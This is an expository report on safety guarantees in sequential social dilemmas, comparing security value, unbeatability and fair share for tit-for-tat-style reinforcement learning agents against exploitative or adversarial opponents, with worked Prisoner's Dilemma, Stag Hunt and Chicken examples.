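# Safety guarantees in sequential social dilemmas: what tit-for-tat-style agents do and do not guarantee against exploitative opponents

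## Social dilemmas over time and three meanings of safety

In a social dilemma, everyone does better if everyone cooperates, but each participant who cooperates risks a loss or gives up a private gain. Fishing fleets that share a stock of fish face this problem, as do self-driving cars from rival companies that meet at a junction. A sequential social dilemma plays out over many steps, so cooperating and defecting (failing to cooperate) are ways of behaving over time rather than single moves labelled "cooperate" or "defect".

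Researchers have built many artificial agents for such games, and most protect themselves through reciprocity, cooperating with cooperators and retaliating against defectors. They are modeled on tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Anatol Rapoport entered it in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, where it did famously well. People often call these agents safe, or hard to exploit, but "exploit" has at least three meanings here, and an agent that is secure in one sense can be helpless in another.

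### The two basic games

In the simplest social dilemmas, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets R (reward) when both cooperate and P (punishment) when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S (sucker). *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo et al., 2017) lists the conditions that make such a game a dilemma: R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and at least one of T > R and P > S. Because 2R > T + S, steady cooperation beats taking turns exploiting each other. T > R is called greed, because a player gains by defecting on a cooperator, and P > S is called fear, because a player who expects defection does better to defect too.

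In the Prisoner's Dilemma both motives are present. The Stag Hunt has only fear: two hunters can bring down a stag together, but the one who turns up alone goes hungry, and would have done better to hunt hares. (A third classic, Chicken, has only greed. Two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves they crash.)

The running example is the Prisoner's Dilemma that Roman, Dennis and colleagues used to test their agents over 100 rounds in *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (2021). Their Stag Hunt is a second example.

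| Outcome for one player | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| T: defects on a cooperator | 1 | 0.75 |
| R: both cooperate | 0.75 | 1 |
| P: both defect | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| S: cooperates with a defector | 0 | 0 |

Two players who cooperate for all 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma earn 75 each, and two who always defect earn 25 each. The game is hard because defecting earns more in any single round, whatever the other player does (1 instead of 0.75 if the other cooperates, 0.25 instead of 0 if the other defects).

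### Repetition, policies and best responses

In a repeated game, players play the same matrix game many times and can remember earlier rounds. Each player follows a policy, a rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. A best response to an opponent is a policy that earns as much as possible against that opponent. Over 100 rounds, the best response need not be defection, because the opponent may react.

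Grim trigger is an opponent that cooperates until somebody defects and then defects for good. Over 100 rounds against it, an agent that always defects earns 1 in the first round and 0.25 in each of the other 99, for a total of 25.75. An agent that cooperates for 99 rounds and defects in the last earns 75.25, and one that always cooperates earns 75. External regret, the default measure of how much a learner missed, compares that 75 with the 100 that constant defection would have earned against the same 100 cooperative moves. The resulting regret of 25 is the wrong measure here, because grim trigger would have stopped cooperating after the first defection. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) makes the general point that one deviation in an early round can change how opponents play long afterwards.

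Learning agents find their policies by trial and error, usually through reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour to raise its reward. The agent often trains with a copy of itself, which is called self-play. This is convenient, but it gives the agent no experience with other kinds of agents.

For anything richer than a matrix, researchers use Markov games. A Markov game has a set of states. At each step every player observes all or part of the current state and acts, and the state and the joint actions together fix each player's reward and the probabilities of the next state. A policy maps observations to probabilities over actions. Player $i$'s long-term payoff is usually a discounted sum,

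$$V_i = E\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_i(t)\Big],$$

where $r_i(t)$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much the future counts. At 0.99, the default in the experiments of Leibo and colleagues, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. A matrix game is a Markov game with a single state. The totals of 75 and 25 above are plain sums, without discounting.

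### Cooperation as a property of policies

In a Markov game, there is generally no single action that counts as cooperation, so Leibo and colleagues classify whole policies instead. They start with two separate sets of policies, one cooperative and one defecting. They draw policies from these sets, let them play each other, and average the long-term payoffs for each pairing. This gives the four payoffs R, P, S and T of a matrix game in which each move is a choice of policy. The Markov game is a sequential social dilemma if, from some state, these payoffs satisfy the same inequalities as before.

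In their Gathering game, for example, two players move around a grid and collect apples worth one point each, which grow back after a delay. Each player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, so the only benefit of removing a rival is the apples it fails to eat while it is gone. The researchers therefore used the rate of beam use as their measure of defection. Agents trained with scarce apples and long removals became aggressive and served as the defectors, while agents trained with plentiful apples and short removals served as the cooperators. In most settings where the measured payoffs formed a social dilemma, it was a Prisoner's Dilemma. Greed arises because removing a peaceful rival leaves more apples for the aggressor. Fear arises because two aggressive players keep removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the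 apples, whereas a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never does.

All this makes reciprocity harder. Tit-for-tat copies the opponent's last move, but in Gathering that move might be a step to the left, and copying it would not reciprocate cooperation or defection. Aggression there is also a matter of degree. The definition uses two thresholds, and a policy that fires occasionally may fall between them and count as neither. Retaliating also takes skill, because an agent that punishes with the beam has to learn to aim it. Leibo and colleagues found that agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering, which they attributed to the difficulty of aiming at a moving rival.

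### Security value, unbeatability and fair share

The security value is the highest average payoff that a player can guarantee itself whatever the others do. In symbols,

$$v = \max_{\sigma} \min_{\tau} E[u(\sigma, \tau)],$$

where $\sigma$ ranges over the player's own strategies, $\tau$ over the opponent's, and $u$ is the player's payoff. Papers also call it the maximin or minimax value. In the running example, let the player cooperate with probability $p$. Against a defector it expects 0.25(1 − p), and against a cooperator 1 − 0.25p. The defector is always the worse case, and the player does best against it by setting p to zero. So the security value is 0.25 per round, or 25 over the match, and constant defection secures it. (The Stag Hunt has the same security value, for the same reason.)

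Roman and colleagues call a strategy safe if its expected payoff never falls below the security value against any opponent, and epsilon-safe if it never falls more than a small amount epsilon below that value. Epsilon can limit the loss in each round or over the whole match. *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004), which introduced epsilon-safe strategies, limits the loss in each round. With an epsilon of 0.01 per round, an agent in the running example may cooperate 4% of the time, since it loses 0.25 each time it cooperates with a defector. Over 100 rounds it could then lose 1 point and finish with 24. If the 0.01 applied to the whole match, a 4% chance of cooperating in a single round would use it up, unless the agent had meanwhile made gains that it could risk. Risking such gains is the idea behind ARCTIC, the algorithm that Roman and colleagues propose.

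Unbeatability concerns the gap between the two players' scores. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, call a rule essentially unbeatable if no opponent can ever get ahead of it by more than the largest gap possible in a single round. In the running example, that gap is 1 point, however many rounds are played. They prove that tit-for-tat has this property in every symmetric game with two actions. The property does not limit how badly both players can do together.

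In their version of Chicken, two drivers who swerve get 3 each, a driver who goes straight against a swerver gets 4 and leaves the swerver 1, and a crash gives both 0. The security value is 1 per round, which a driver can guarantee by always swerving. A driver who always goes straight can never be outscored, but if it meets another driver who does the same, both get 0 over 100 rounds, when either could have guaranteed 100 points by swerving. A driver who always swerves is safe in the sense that it always gets at least the security value, but over 100 rounds it loses 400 to 100 to an opponent who always goes straight.

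In the running example, the two properties are more closely related, which may be why people confuse them. A player who finishes level or ahead cannot have scored below 25. For every round in which the opponent took advantage of it, there was a round in which it took advantage of the opponent, and together those two rounds gave it 1 point, twice what it would have earned from two rounds of mutual defection. But a player who scores at least 25 can still finish behind, as the figures below show.

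The fair share is the payoff that a player would get under an agreed cooperative solution, and it lies above the security value. Which solution to agree on is a real question when the game is lopsided. DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021), in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, use the egalitarian bargaining solution: take each player's gain over its security value, and choose the outcome, coin flips allowed, that makes the smaller of the two gains as large as possible. In the running example this is mutual cooperation, 0.75 per round. In their own version of Chicken it is something else. There two yielding players get 0.5 each, a player who yields alone gets 0.25 while the other gets 1, and a clash gives both 0. Taking turns, or flipping a coin each round, gives both 0.625, better than yielding together. (That game breaks the condition 2R > T + S, so by the stricter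 definition it is not a social dilemma at all.)

Four ways in which the 100 rounds of the running example might go keep the three standards apart:

| Course of play | Agent's total | Opponent's total | Below the security value of 25? | Out-scored? | Below the fair share of 75? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 75 | 75 | No | No | No |
| Both always defect | 25 | 25 | No | No | Yes |
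| Both cooperate for 50 rounds, then only the agent does | 37.5 | 87.5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agent always cooperates, opponent always defects | 0 | 100 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Constant defection is safe and unbeatable, but against a strategy that would reciprocate cooperation, such as grim trigger, it gives up about two thirds of the payoff it could have earned.

### Adversaries and exploiters

An adversary aims to lower the agent's payoff, while an exploiter aims to raise its own payoff and lowers the agent's only as a by-product. Roman and colleagues make this distinction in their conclusion, where they concede that ARCTIC defends against adversaries but that an exploiter could still leave it with less than its fair share.

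An exploiter and an adversary behave identically in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. They also both defect in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, they behave differently against an agent that always cooperates. The exploiter cooperates too, because cooperating earns it 1 and defecting earns it 0.75. The adversary defects, accepting 0.25 less for itself to reduce the agent's payoff by 1.

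A threat that deters a self-interested opponent may not deter an adversary. In DiGiovanni and Tewari's version of Chicken, suppose that one player commits to the aggressive action every round, a strategy they call a bully. The other player's best reply is to yield and get 0.25, which is exactly its security value, so yielding meets the standard of safety. If it refused to yield, both would get 0, and the bully, who had been getting 1 per round, would have reason to settle for 0.625. That threat works only on an opponent who cares about their own payoff; an adversary would be content with 0 each. Reciprocity is a threat of this sort, and its natural aim is an incentive property: a self-interested partner should earn most by cooperating. This incentive has no effect on an adversary, so the only protection left is the guaranteed minimum payoff.

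### Guarantees and test scores

A guarantee covers every opponent in a stated class, including ones nobody has written yet, while a test score covers only the opponents that someone tried. McCracken and Bowling provide both kinds of evidence. They prove that an agent using their method earns, on average and in the long run, at least the security value against any opponent. They also added the method to 24 programs from a Rock-Paper-Scissors competition and ran 50 tournaments for each. Fifteen programs scored significantly higher with it, and none scored significantly lower. This result is encouraging, but it applies only to those programs and the rivals they faced. A guarantee also doesn't ensure a high ranking. One entrant in the same competition played at random, which guaranteed that it would break even in expectation against any opponent, but it came 20th out of 25.

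An agent that scores well without a guarantee can do very badly when its opponent changes. Roman and colleagues trained a standard reinforcement learning agent on their Stag Hunt. It scored 99.53 out of a possible 100 with a copy of itself and 0.13 with an adversary, where constant defection would have secured 25. In a game like Gathering, the equivalent of that 25, the security value, is hard to determine. The measured P is an average over the aggressive policies that training produced, and a rival intent on harm might do more damage than any of them. Roman and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs to know the security value, which is less accessible in larger environments.

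What an agent can guarantee depends on the class of opponents it may face. DiGiovanni and Tewari state their results separately for opponents with short memories, learners and arbitrary opponents. They recall the known result that no agent can guarantee a best response to an opponent that may be either grim trigger or an unconditional cooperator. The two look identical until the agent defects. If the agent never defects, it earns 75 against an unconditional cooperator, when defecting would have earned 100. If it defects in the first round to find out which opponent it faces, it can earn at most 25.75 against grim trigger.

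## Why reciprocity became the usual defence in multi-agent reinforcement learning

The easiest agent to train for a social dilemma is one that pursues its own reward, and two such agents usually end up defecting on each other. Roman and colleagues let two copies of a standard learner play the Prisoner's Dilemma of the running example for 100 rounds. Each finished with 25.01 points, almost exactly the return from constant defection. Each learner treats the other as part of its environment and adjusts its own behaviour in small steps. Whatever the other does, defecting slightly more often increases the learner's reward. Once both defect all the time, neither gains by changing alone.

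A designer can reward each agent for both players' points instead of only its own. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, tried both kinds of training in a game called Coins. Two players, each assigned a colour, move around a five-by-five board where coins of both colours appear. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but taking a coin of the other player's colour costs the other player 2 points. Agents trained selfishly took coins of both colours and averaged 2 points a game with each other. Agents trained on the sum of rewards left each other's coins alone and averaged 68. But when one of these cooperators met a selfish agent, it scored 58 points less than a selfish agent would have scored in its place.

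Roman and colleagues found the same weakness in an agent they had trained among partners that gave weight to its payoff as long as it cooperated. Over 100 rounds against the standard learner, the agent got 9.91 points and the learner got 70.29. Constant defection would have secured the agent 25 points, but an agent that always defects fails to establish cooperation, just as the selfish learners did.

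Reciprocity is among the least demanding ways out of a social dilemma. Tit-for-tat requires only a memory of the other player's last move and no knowledge of their payoffs. In the running example, it earns 75 with either a copy of itself or an unconditional cooperator. Against a constant defector, it loses the first round and then defects too, earning 24.75. Lerer and Peysakhovich add that it is simple to explain to a partner, and that a partner who knows about it does best by cooperating.

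Learning agents can't be relied on to discover reciprocity by themselves. In Coins, they would first need some memory, because the board doesn't show who took whose coins earlier. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that memory alone is not enough, because mutual defection remains stable and, even in the simplest repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, can attract learners more strongly than cooperation does. This is why they, and many designers after them, built the reciprocal rule in by hand.

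### Axelrod's tournaments

By then tit-for-tat had been famous for decades. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, had asked experts in game theory for programs to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and he reported the results in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). Each of the 14 entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. In each round, a player scored 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Two players who always cooperated would earn 600 points each, and two who always defected would earn 200 each. Total points decided the ranking, and tit-for-tat won with an average of 504 per pairing, while the runner-up averaged 500.

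Tit-for-tat also won Axelrod's second tournament, described in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). The 62 entrants knew the results of the first tournament and could design against them. They did not know how long each match would last, so nobody could plan a safe defection for the final round.

In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod traces this success to four properties. Tit-for-tat is nice, meaning it is never the first to defect. It is provokable, meaning it answers a defection at once. It is forgiving, meaning it returns to cooperation as soon as the other player does. And it is clear enough for the other player to work out what it is doing and adapt. Provokability surprised him most, because he had begun the project believing that one should be slow to anger. He came to think that the other player learns from a delayed response that defection pays.

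*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reanalyses the scores from Axelrod's first tournament and shows that tit-for-tat's win depended on the format. (This is Amnon Rapoport, not Anatol.) Tit-for-tat never outscored an opponent in a match, so a ranking by matches won would have put it last. The paper also tests a format in which the 15 programs are divided into three groups of five and the group winners meet in a final. Across all 756,756 possible divisions, tit-for-tat won 11% of the tournaments, while the original runner-up won 30%.

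The second tournament has held up better. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran programs running again and repeated the event 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the repeats. Otto Borufsen's entry, which won 31%, is an elaborated tit-for-tat that can escape cycles of retaliation and checks every 25 moves for opponents who seem random or mostly hostile. The field suited both, since the average program cooperated 75% of the time. When Knight and colleagues enlarged the field to 272 strategies, Borufsen's entry was the best of the originals, in 16th place, and tit-for-tat ranked lower. When each move had a 1% chance of coming out wrong, tit-for-tat fell below tenth place even among the original entries. These reruns support reciprocity as a general approach more than tit-for-tat in particular.

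For safety, the individual scores matter more than the rankings. In its worst pairing of the first tournament, tit-for-tat scored 225 points to its opponent's 230, still more than the 200 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. But the entrants' goal under the rules was to maximise their own points, so they had no reason to submit a strategy that would give up points to hurt tit-for-tat.

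### The folk theorem

Theorists had a more general argument for reciprocity, which goes by the name of the folk theorem because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. The running example shows how it works. Suppose that the game has no fixed end, that each player discounts the future by a factor $\gamma$ per round, and that both players follow grim trigger. A player who keeps cooperating gets 0.75 in every round. A player who defects now gets 1 in this round and 0.25 in all later ones. Cooperating is at least as good when

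$$\frac{0.75}{1-\gamma} \;\ge\; 1 + \frac{0.25\,\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

which works out as $\gamma \ge 1/3$. Defecting gains 0.25 once and then costs 0.5 in every round that follows, so only a very impatient player would do it. If $\gamma$ is at least 1/3, each player's grim trigger is a best response to the other's, and a pair of strategies like this is a Nash equilibrium.

The theorem extends this to other games and other outcomes. If two players are patient enough, the threat of later punishment can sustain in equilibrium any pair of average payoffs that they could reach together and that gives each player more than its security value.

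Cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma depends on the players not knowing which round is the last. Axelrod explains that two players who know this have no reason to cooperate in the last round, because neither can be punished afterwards. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Cooperation also needs what he calls a sufficiently large "shadow of the future", which means that the players must be likely enough to meet again and must care enough about those later meetings.

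This reasoning applies to players who respond to incentives. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating alone, but the equilibrium doesn't limit the others' losses if someone deviates anyway. The punishment has to be severe enough to deter deviation, but it need not protect the punisher. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting both punishes the other player and secures the defector 0.25 per round. No action does both in DiGiovanni and Tewari's version of Chicken, where a player secures 0.25 by yielding but can punish only by being aggressive.

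The theorem also allows too many equilibria to guide the design of an agent. Permanent mutual defection is one, and so are many lopsided bargains in which one player keeps most of the gain. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore set aside the search for equilibria and asked, as Axelrod had, what a single good agent should do when it cannot choose its partner.

### How far tit-for-tat dominates the field

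Roman and colleagues wrote in 2021 that "most research is concerned with adapting tit-for-tat like mechanisms to handle adversaries", though their own survey of learning agents covers a wider range of methods, two of them reciprocal. The first is approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), which Lerer and Peysakhovich built for games like Coins. In the second, by Tom Eccles and colleagues, some agents pursue their own reward while others learn to match how nice those agents are.

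Other researchers change what the agent wants. An inequity-averse agent dislikes unequal outcomes, and the usual formula comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. If the agent gets $x$ and the other player gets $y$, the agent acts as if its payoff were

$$x - a\max(y - x,\, 0) - b\max(x - y,\, 0),$$

where $a$ measures envy and $b$ guilt. In the running example, defecting on a cooperator is then worth $1 - b$, so any $b$ above 0.25 makes cooperation the better reply and turns the game into a Stag Hunt. Against a known defector the agent still prefers to defect, which looks like protection. But envy can also make it hurt itself. In the same version of Chicken, yielding to a constant aggressor gives the agent 0.25 and the aggressor 1, which the agent values at $0.25 - 0.75a$. If $a$ is above 1/3 it would rather clash and get nothing, and so it falls below its security value. Natasha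 Jaques and colleagues reward social influence instead, meaning that an agent earns a bonus when its actions change what others do. The bonus can encourage agents to coordinate, but it puts no lower limit on what an agent earns.

Other methods model the opponent. LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) accounts for how the other agent will learn from what happens. CMLeS (Convergence with Model Learning and Safety) models opponents with limited memory. Safety is one of its stated aims, so it also belongs partly with the methods that build in an explicit minimum payoff for the agent. Those methods include ARCTIC and McCracken and Bowling's work on Rock-Paper-Scissors. The agents of Eccles and colleagues also fall into two groups, because they reciprocate but learn to do so through an altered reward.

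By count, reciprocity is one family among several, so "most" is too strong. But the sentence directly follows a remark about the lack of work on safety in sequential social dilemmas, and it is closer to the truth on that narrower subject. When designers of these agents have worried about a partner who takes advantage, they have mostly used some form of conditional cooperation. The word "adversaries" is harder to defend, because the opponent Lerer and Peysakhovich had in mind was a selfish agent trying to collect coins, which this report calls an exploiter.

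### Reciprocal Q-augmentation

A recent paper shows how durable the approach is. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, wanted an agent that could cooperate, resist exploitation and draw cooperation out of a selfish partner, while seeing only its own rewards. Their starting point is the Q-function, a learned estimate of the total future reward that follows from taking certain actions in a given state. The agent also learns to predict how its partner will respond to each action it might take. It then adds a second term to its Q-function:

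$$Q^C(s, a_i, a_j) = Q(s, a_i, a_j) + \alpha\, Q(s, \hat a_j, a_i).$$

Here $a_i$ is the agent's own action, $a_j$ is the partner's action and $\hat a_j$ is the predicted response. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, estimates the partner's payoff as what the agent would earn in the partner's position. This requires both players to have the same actions and face roughly the same kind of game, although their payoffs can differ in size.

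Morri and colleagues used a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. In a single round with $\alpha = 1$, the agent adds its partner's payoff to its own. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting 4 + 0 = 4. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 0 + 4 = 4 and defecting 1 + 1 = 2. The agent therefore cooperates either way, and a selfish partner can exploit it. When paired with an agent trained by PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm), the cooperative agent averaged 0.7 and the PPO agent 3.7. Constant defection would have guaranteed the cooperative agent at least 1.

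The remedy is a version of tit-for-tat. Changing the plus sign in the formula to a minus gives the agent a second policy, aimed at lowering the partner's payoff. The agent starts with the cooperative policy and keeps a running total of how much the partner's actions have reduced its own payoff, compared with what it would expect from a cooperative partner. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps, then resets the total and cooperates again. Morri and colleagues adapted this switch from amTFT.

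They tested it in three matrix games. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. Both receive the lower number, but whoever named it gets 2 extra and the other player loses 2, so each is tempted to undercut the other. The table gives the two players' joint payoff.

| Game | Best possible | Two PPO agents | PPO with a pre-trained switching agent | PPO with a switching agent that is still learning |
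|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only mutual cooperation yields a combined payoff of 6, so the switching agent must have been getting almost 3 per round. It had induced a partner that previously exploited it to cooperate, without ever seeing that partner's rewards.

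Results were less clear in CleanUp-Lite, a small grid game in which apples grow only if somebody does the unrewarded work of cleaning a river, and players can zap each other out of action for five rounds. Two PPO agents earned an average combined reward of 14. The average was 16 when a PPO agent played with the switching agent and 18 when it played with the purely cooperative one, but results varied so much between runs that these differences may mean little. The switching agent tried to zap its partner far more often, and the partner cleaned somewhat more. Morri and colleagues suggest that retaliation helps less where the main difficulty is dividing up the work.

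They tested the agent only with copies of itself and with PPO agents, which are trained to maximise reward, and they proved no minimum payoff. The design cannot guarantee even the security value against an opponent that defects persistently enough. Suppose the partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma always defects, the tally takes $m$ rounds to pass the threshold, and each punishment lasts $K$ rounds. The agent repeatedly gets 0 for $m$ rounds and then 1 for $K$ rounds, averaging $K/(K+m)$. This is below the security value of 1, so the total shortfall grows as long as the game continues.

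### Incentives and the worst case

This may matter less than it seems, because most of the parties an agent will deal with want something for themselves, and hurting the agent at their own expense does not get it for them. Axelrod gives an extreme example from the trenches of the First World War, where soldiers on the western front often refrained from shooting to kill as long as the other side did the same. One soldier remarked in 1915 that it would be easy to shell the road used to bring up the enemy's rations, but that the enemy would then do the same to his. Their commanders had ordered them to fight, but the same small units faced each other for months, so whoever broke the truce could expect to suffer for it. If reciprocity can restrain people at war, a designer might reasonably expect it to restrain a trading partner.

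In the running example, tit-for-tat scores 49.25 points more than constant defection over 100 rounds with a partner who reciprocates, and 0.25 points less with a partner who always defects. If those are the only two kinds of partner, tit-for-tat has the higher expected score as long as more than about 1 partner in 200 reciprocates. Similarly, Axelrod says that in a population of unconditional defectors, a lone cooperator cannot prosper but a small cluster of reciprocators can, even if only a small proportion of their dealings are with each other.

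The odds are this good partly because tit-for-tat's punishment is also its safest action in this game, so it loses very little. That isn't true in games like Chicken. We also can't tell from truces that held how often a counterpart intends harm. And a self-interested party may have interests that the payoffs don't include. Roman and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars from different companies. If one company gains customers whenever a rival's cars look slow or clumsy, it may accept delays to its own cars to cause worse ones for the rival's. The company is only pursuing profit, but at the junction its cars behave as adversaries, and the threat of a delay in return may not stop them.

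## Tit-for-tat in repeated matrix games: the exact guarantees and their limits

In the running example, tit-for-tat scores 24.75 points over 100 rounds against a constant defector, and no opponent can hold it to less. This guarantee depends on the payoffs and fails in some Prisoner's Dilemmas.

### A bound on the total loss

The bound has a short derivation. Tit-for-tat's payoff in any round depends only on the opponent's current move and the opponent's previous move, which tit-for-tat is now copying. (In the first round it acts as if the opponent had just cooperated.)

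| Opponent's previous move | Opponent's current move | Tit-for-tat's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | R |
| Cooperate | Defect | S |
| Defect | Defect | P |
| Defect | Cooperate | T |

Tit-for-tat gets S only when the opponent switches from cooperating to defecting, and T only when the opponent switches back. The opponent can't switch to defection twice without switching back in between, so tit-for-tat gets S at most one more time than it gets T. In the remaining rounds it gets R or P, so never less than P.

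Now suppose that T + S ≥ 2P. An S round and a T round together then pay at least as much as two rounds of mutual defection, and at most one S round is left without a partner. Over $n$ rounds,

$$\text{total} \;\ge\; nP - (P - S).$$

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, P is the security value, so tit-for-tat can fall short of its security total by at most P − S, however long the match lasts. In the running example that is 0.25, so tit-for-tat is epsilon-safe over the whole match, not just per round. The same figure holds in the Stag Hunt. The switching agent of Morri and colleagues had no such limit on its total shortfall.

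Most familiar versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma meet the condition. In Axelrod's tournaments, T + S was 5 and 2P was 2. The condition also holds whenever cooperating means giving up $c$ to give the other player a larger benefit $b$, because then T + S is $b - c$ and P is zero.

The definition of a social dilemma doesn't require this condition, though. For example, T = 1, R = 0.9, P = 0.6 and S = 0 satisfy every inequality that Leibo and colleagues list, but T + S is 1 and 2P is 1.2. Suppose the opponent alternates between defecting and cooperating, starting with defection. By the table above, tit-for-tat gets 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, for a total of 50 over 100 rounds, whereas constant defection guarantees at least 60. The shortfall averages 0.1 per round, so the total loss grows with the length of the game. The opponent also finishes with 50, so comparing the two players' scores would not reveal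 the shortfall.

Only an adversary would make the attack in this second derivation. The opponent would have earned 90 by cooperating throughout and 60.4 by always defecting. Switching from constant defection to alternation lowers the opponent's score by 10.4 points and tit-for-tat's by 9.4.

In Chicken the bound fails more badly, because mutual defection yields less than the security value. In the version used by Duersch and colleagues, a tit-for-tat player facing an opponent that always goes straight swerves in the first round for 1 point and then crashes in the other 99. It finishes with 1 point, whereas always swerving would have guaranteed it 100. Its opponent finishes only 3 points ahead, with 4.

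### When no opponent can pull ahead

That small lead is an instance of a theorem by Duersch and colleagues, who prove that tit-for-tat is essentially unbeatable in a symmetric two-player game if and only if the game is an exact potential game. These games have a single function of the two players' actions such that, whenever either player alone changes its action, that player's payoff changes by exactly as much as the function does.

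For the proof they use an equivalent condition. Let $\Delta(x, y)$ be the amount by which a player choosing $x$ out-scores an opponent choosing $y$ in one round. The game is an exact potential game when

$$\Delta(x, y) = f(x) - f(y)$$

for some function $f$. Each action then has a fixed strength, and the gap in any round is the difference between the two strengths. In the running example, defection has strength 1 and cooperation has strength 0.

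Suppose that the opponent plays $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_m$ and that tit-for-tat plays some first action $y_0$ and then copies. The opponent's lead is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{m} \big(f(x_t) - f(y_t)\big) = f(x_m) - f(y_0).$$

The strength of each action counts toward the opponent's lead when the opponent plays it and against that lead one round later, when tit-for-tat copies it. Everything cancels except the opponent's last action and tit-for-tat's first, so the total gap is one that could have arisen in a single round. In the running example, the opponent is ahead by exactly 1 if its latest move was a defection, and otherwise the scores are level. This holds even if the opponent knows it is facing tit-for-tat and has unlimited patience and foresight.

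For the other direction, suppose the opponent cycles through three actions while tit-for-tat follows one step behind. If a full cycle gained the opponent anything, it could repeat the cycle forever and gain without limit, so no cycle gains anything in a game where tit-for-tat is essentially unbeatable. Running the cycle backwards reverses the sign of every gap, and the reversed cycle can't gain anything either, so the gaps must sum to exactly zero. Since this holds for every three-action cycle, we can pick any action $z$ as a benchmark, call $\Delta(x, z)$ the strength of $x$, and recover the formula above.

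Every symmetric game with two actions qualifies, since there is only one gap to account for. Duersch and colleagues also list some larger games used in economics, including two firms choosing how much to produce when price falls linearly with total output, and many public goods games. Tit-for-tat compares even more favorably with learners that form beliefs about the opponent from its past play and respond to them, because a stubborn opponent can outscore such learners without limit in games where committing first is an advantage.

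They also give a game with three actions in which tit-for-tat fails. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0 | 0, −1 | −1, 0 |
| **B** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 10 |
| **C** | 0, −1 | 10, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the opponent cycles through A, B and C, and tit-for-tat copies its previous move. The opponent loses 1 point when it plays B against A, gains 10 when it plays C against B, and loses 1 when it plays A against C. Tit-for-tat gets 0 each time. The opponent gains 8 points every three rounds, so after 300 rounds the score is 800 to 0.

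Yet this opponent has not pushed tit-for-tat below its security value. Playing C guarantees at least 0, and nobody can earn more than 0 against an opponent that always plays A, so the security value is 0, exactly what tit-for-tat received. In the game with P = 0.6 the opposite happened, and tit-for-tat fell steadily below its security value without being out-scored. (The three-action game has an attack of that kind as well. An opponent that alternates between A and C costs both players 1 point every two rounds.)

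The imitate-if-better rule avoids the 800-point defeat because it copies the opponent's last action only when that action has just out-scored its own. An opponent can lead it to C but never away from it, because no action out-scores C. Duersch and colleagues show that in exact potential games a class of imitation rules is essentially unbeatable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the class includes constant defection and grim trigger. It excludes tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, and win-stay-lose-shift, a forgiving rule discussed below.

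### More players, and copying somebody else

With more than two players, the agent has to choose whom to copy. Ueda (2023), in *Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies*, studies games in which all players have the same actions and interchangeable positions. Such a game is unexploitable if every set of actions the players might be restricted to contains one that never earns less than the highest-earning other player gets. Ueda proves that imitate-if-better, which copies the highest-earning player whenever the agent has been doing worse, is unbeatable in unexploitable games. "Unbeatable" is weaker here than in Duersch and colleagues' theorem. The agent's long-run average payoff is at least as high as every other player's, but its total payoff can fall behind by an amount that grows slowly.

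The main example is a public goods game. Each of $N$ players can pay $c$ into a pot, the pot grows by a factor between 1 and $N$, and all players share it equally. Anyone who doesn't pay finishes the round $c$ ahead of anyone who does. Ueda's analogue of tit-for-tat contributes only if all the others contributed in the previous round, so with two players it is ordinary tit-for-tat.

In this game the rule guarantees more than the long-run average suggests, because every contribution the agent makes after its first follows a round in which all the others contributed. So nobody's count of contributions can fall more than one behind the agent's, and nobody's total payoff can ever be more than $c$ ahead. Imitate-if-better is harsher, because it stops contributing for good once somebody fails to contribute.

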